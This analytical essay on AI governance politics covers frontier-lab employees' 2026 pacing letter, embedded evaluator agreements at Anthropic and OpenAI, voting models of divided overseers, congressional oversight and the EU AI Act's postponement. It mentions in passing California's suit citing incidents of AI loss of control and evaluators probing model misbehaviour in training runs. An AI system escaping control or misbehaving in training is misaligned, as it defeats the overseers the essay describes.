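In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. A copy from late July lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

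The signatories agreed on the request but on little else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

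In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the letter's wide support partly to its modest request. It asked for preparations for a later slowdown, so people could sign without believing that it was already time to slow down. It also avoided words such as "pause" and didn't spell out the worst risks.

Under the model, such a coalition should last because the signatories didn't promise to delay an AI model or give up any income, so they gain nothing by leaving. The letter may still have been useful. Schulman wrote that it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. If several companies would slow down as long as the others did too, each has to know this about the others before it can safely offer to do so.

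The signatories spoke only for themselves, and their employers were less united. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing. Meta declined to comment, although the chief scientist of its AI division had signed, and Google didn't immediately respond.

### A pledge and a promise to match it

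Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps that would go further. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

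Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not anyone followed. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. A company that can't see whether its rivals have slowed down has little reason to slow down itself.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI would also use evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

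Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A leading company does have an interest in a collective slowdown, which could preserve its lead. The objection applies more to Amodei's second step than to his first, which exposes Anthropic to outsiders even if its rivals do nothing.

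On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

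OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
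| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff, which differ for each assessor |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Publication | No veto over findings; METR can publicly question redactions | Reports after redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

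*Compiled from Reuters, Boise State Public Radio and thezvi.*

OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Altman's promise. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job.

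Apollo's terms protect it in some ways. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support his claim that the access is not employee-level.

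Anthropic's other evaluators also get much less than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

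### Staying in while doing less

In the ten-regulator example, each regulator either joins or stays out. OpenAI did something in between by admitting evaluators on easier terms. It could do this because nobody had defined "employee-like access", whereas a company that misses a 15-day reporting deadline clearly breaks the rule.

OpenAI could also ask people to judge it by a second, easier promise, the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under that accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

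Anthropic didn't retaliate by removing METR's evaluators. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had taken further voluntary steps. These choices improve oversight of Anthropic but give OpenAI no reason to do more, since Anthropic's evaluators will stay whatever OpenAI does. Anthropic could have said it would keep its evaluators only as long as OpenAI did the same, but OpenAI might not have believed it, because Anthropic says it wants the evaluators anyway.

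Amodei relies partly on private rewards. He says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, good safety practices attract staff, which is a selective incentive in Olson's sense. But the evidence is his own account, and Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

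Amodei now also wants a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits too, both to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to pace frontier development more generally. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law could penalise companies that never made a pledge. But somebody would still have to enforce it, and the enforcers might disagree.

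### Three overseers who must all agree

Suppose a law requires AI companies to report serious incidents "promptly", and a company has to decide how many days it can take. Three overseers have ideal limits of 2, 5 and 8 days, and each prefers limits closer to her ideal. They can set a limit only if all three consent.

If the company takes eight days, the first two overseers want a shorter limit, but the third is satisfied and blocks the change. If the company takes six days, the third overseer would block any shorter limit, and the other two would block any longer one. The overseers can't unanimously change any limit between two and eight days, so the company can choose whichever it likes best. It can't safely take ten days, because all three would prefer eight.

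Adding an overseer who prefers four days makes no difference, but adding one who prefers 12 days lets the company take four more days. An extra overseer therefore helps the company only if her preference lies outside the existing range.

The reporting deadline depends on how many overseers must agree. If two votes of three were enough, the overseers would settle on five days, since a majority would prefer it to any other deadline. If each overseer could punish the company without the others' consent, the company would have to report within two days to be safe. In that case, adding an overseer can only make the company more careful.

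American AI companies face both arrangements. Changing a federal law requires agreement from both houses of Congress and usually the president, while a state attorney general can sue alone. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. He didn't need the consent of the states that had already sued. Amodei's proposal would preserve much of this independence by making federal rules a minimum that states can exceed.

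### Agencies that bring in more committees

US federal agencies may deliberately use divisions among their overseers. *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems* (Napolio, 2025) examines why agencies issue rules jointly when they could act alone. A bill to overturn a rule from the Department of Homeland Security would normally go to one committee in the House and one in the Senate. If the department issued the rule jointly with the Department of Energy, the bill would probably go to four committees, any of which could stop it.

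Committees may also leave it to one another to investigate an agency. An investigation takes up the time and staff of the committee that conducts it, but everyone in Congress can read the findings. The political scientist Sean Gailmard showed that committees may therefore investigate too little, even if they all agree that somebody should.

More committees can make this worse. Suppose an investigation is worth 2 to every committee and costs 1 to each committee that carries one out. A committee will choose at random whether to investigate only if there is a 50% chance that all the others will hold back. If two committees behave alike, each holds back half the time, so there is no investigation 25% of the time. With four, each holds back about 79% of the time, and there is no investigation about 40% of the time. The problem may be smaller in practice, because real committees can talk to one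 another and a chair who wants publicity may be eager to go first.

Napolio examined 496 pairs of agencies between 1995 and 2018. In an average year, about 11% of pairs under different committees issued at least one joint rule, compared with 3.6% of pairs under the same committees. After statistical adjustments, the gap was between four and eight percentage points. This is surprising at first, because agencies under the same committees tend to work on similar subjects and should have more reasons to cooperate.

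He also compared the same pairs of agencies over time, as the membership of the committees overseeing them changed. A pair was two to four percentage points more likely to issue a joint rule when doing so would widen the disagreement among overseers for both agencies. In 2010, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Transportation jointly set standards for vehicles' greenhouse-gas emissions. A few years later, when a joint rule would no longer have widened the disagreement among the EPA's overseers, the EPA issued stricter standards alone.

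The pattern fits Napolio's theory, but he didn't observe the agencies' motives. Only about 5% of the observations were pairs with the same committees, so a few unusual pairs could affect that comparison. He checked 100 joint rules and found that the law had required cooperation for only five, which makes it less likely that agencies cooperated because they had to. The study measured how often agencies cooperated, not whether Congress then oversaw them less. On that question, earlier research by Clinton, Lewis and Selin found that agencies with more committees overseeing them reported that Congress had less influence on them.

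These findings bear on the dispute over a special House panel on AI, which several incoming committee chairs reportedly opposed. When many committees share oversight of AI, it is easier for each to wait for another to act. A single committee would have no other to wait for, but a company would then have to win over only one chair. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring one committee to investigate while leaving the others free to do so.

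### Complaints in place of inspections

Divided overseers can let other people look for problems. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a *police patrol*, Congress examines a sample of agency actions to look for violations. A *fire alarm* is a procedure that lets citizens and interest groups complain, so Congress has to act only when somebody reports a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because other people do most of the searching.

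"Fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from those affected, suits a coalition whose members disagree. A union and a safety group don't have to agree on what to inspect if each can report the problems it cares about. The complaint system also keeps working after their campaign has ended. But it works only if people know they have been harmed, and applicants rejected by hiring software may not know. Organised groups are also better at complaining than unorganised ones.

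Employees are often the only people who can raise an alarm about an unreleased AI model. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes this harder. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this doesn't help an employee who wants to report something in confidence. OpenAI also fired Korbak and two colleagues. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Mowshowitz fears that the firings will discourage others from talking to outsiders.

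Patrols have limits too. The outside researchers who investigated that attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Inspectors with so little time would benefit from employees who could tell them where to look.

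### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen to a coalition after a law passes but before it is enforced. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, after ambassadors from all 27 member states had endorsed it. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices were to follow a year later.

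In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, refused at first, but that November it proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes to digital laws that included the delay.

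The National Law Review reports that the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so legislators who wanted stricter rules also got one.

This delay required the EU's institutions to agree, because the duties would otherwise have applied on time. Opponents of the deadline therefore needed a coalition to pass the delay, with a majority in Parliament and a large majority of member states. Many of the governments that had endorsed the Act must have accepted the change.

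Some governments that supported delaying enforcement may still have wanted strict rules, but thought it pointless to enforce them before companies knew how to comply. Others had probably never been enthusiastic about the Act, since France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations. The split was clearest between these governments and the civil-society groups, which had wanted the Act mainly to protect people's rights and gained nothing from waiting.

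The European elections of June 2024 also changed who sat in Parliament, so a majority for delay could have formed because supporters of the Act changed their minds or because they lost their seats. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing how members who served both before and after the elections voted on the Act and on the delay. If nearly all of them supported both, researchers could then check whether they accept another postponement in 2027, when the standards should be ready.
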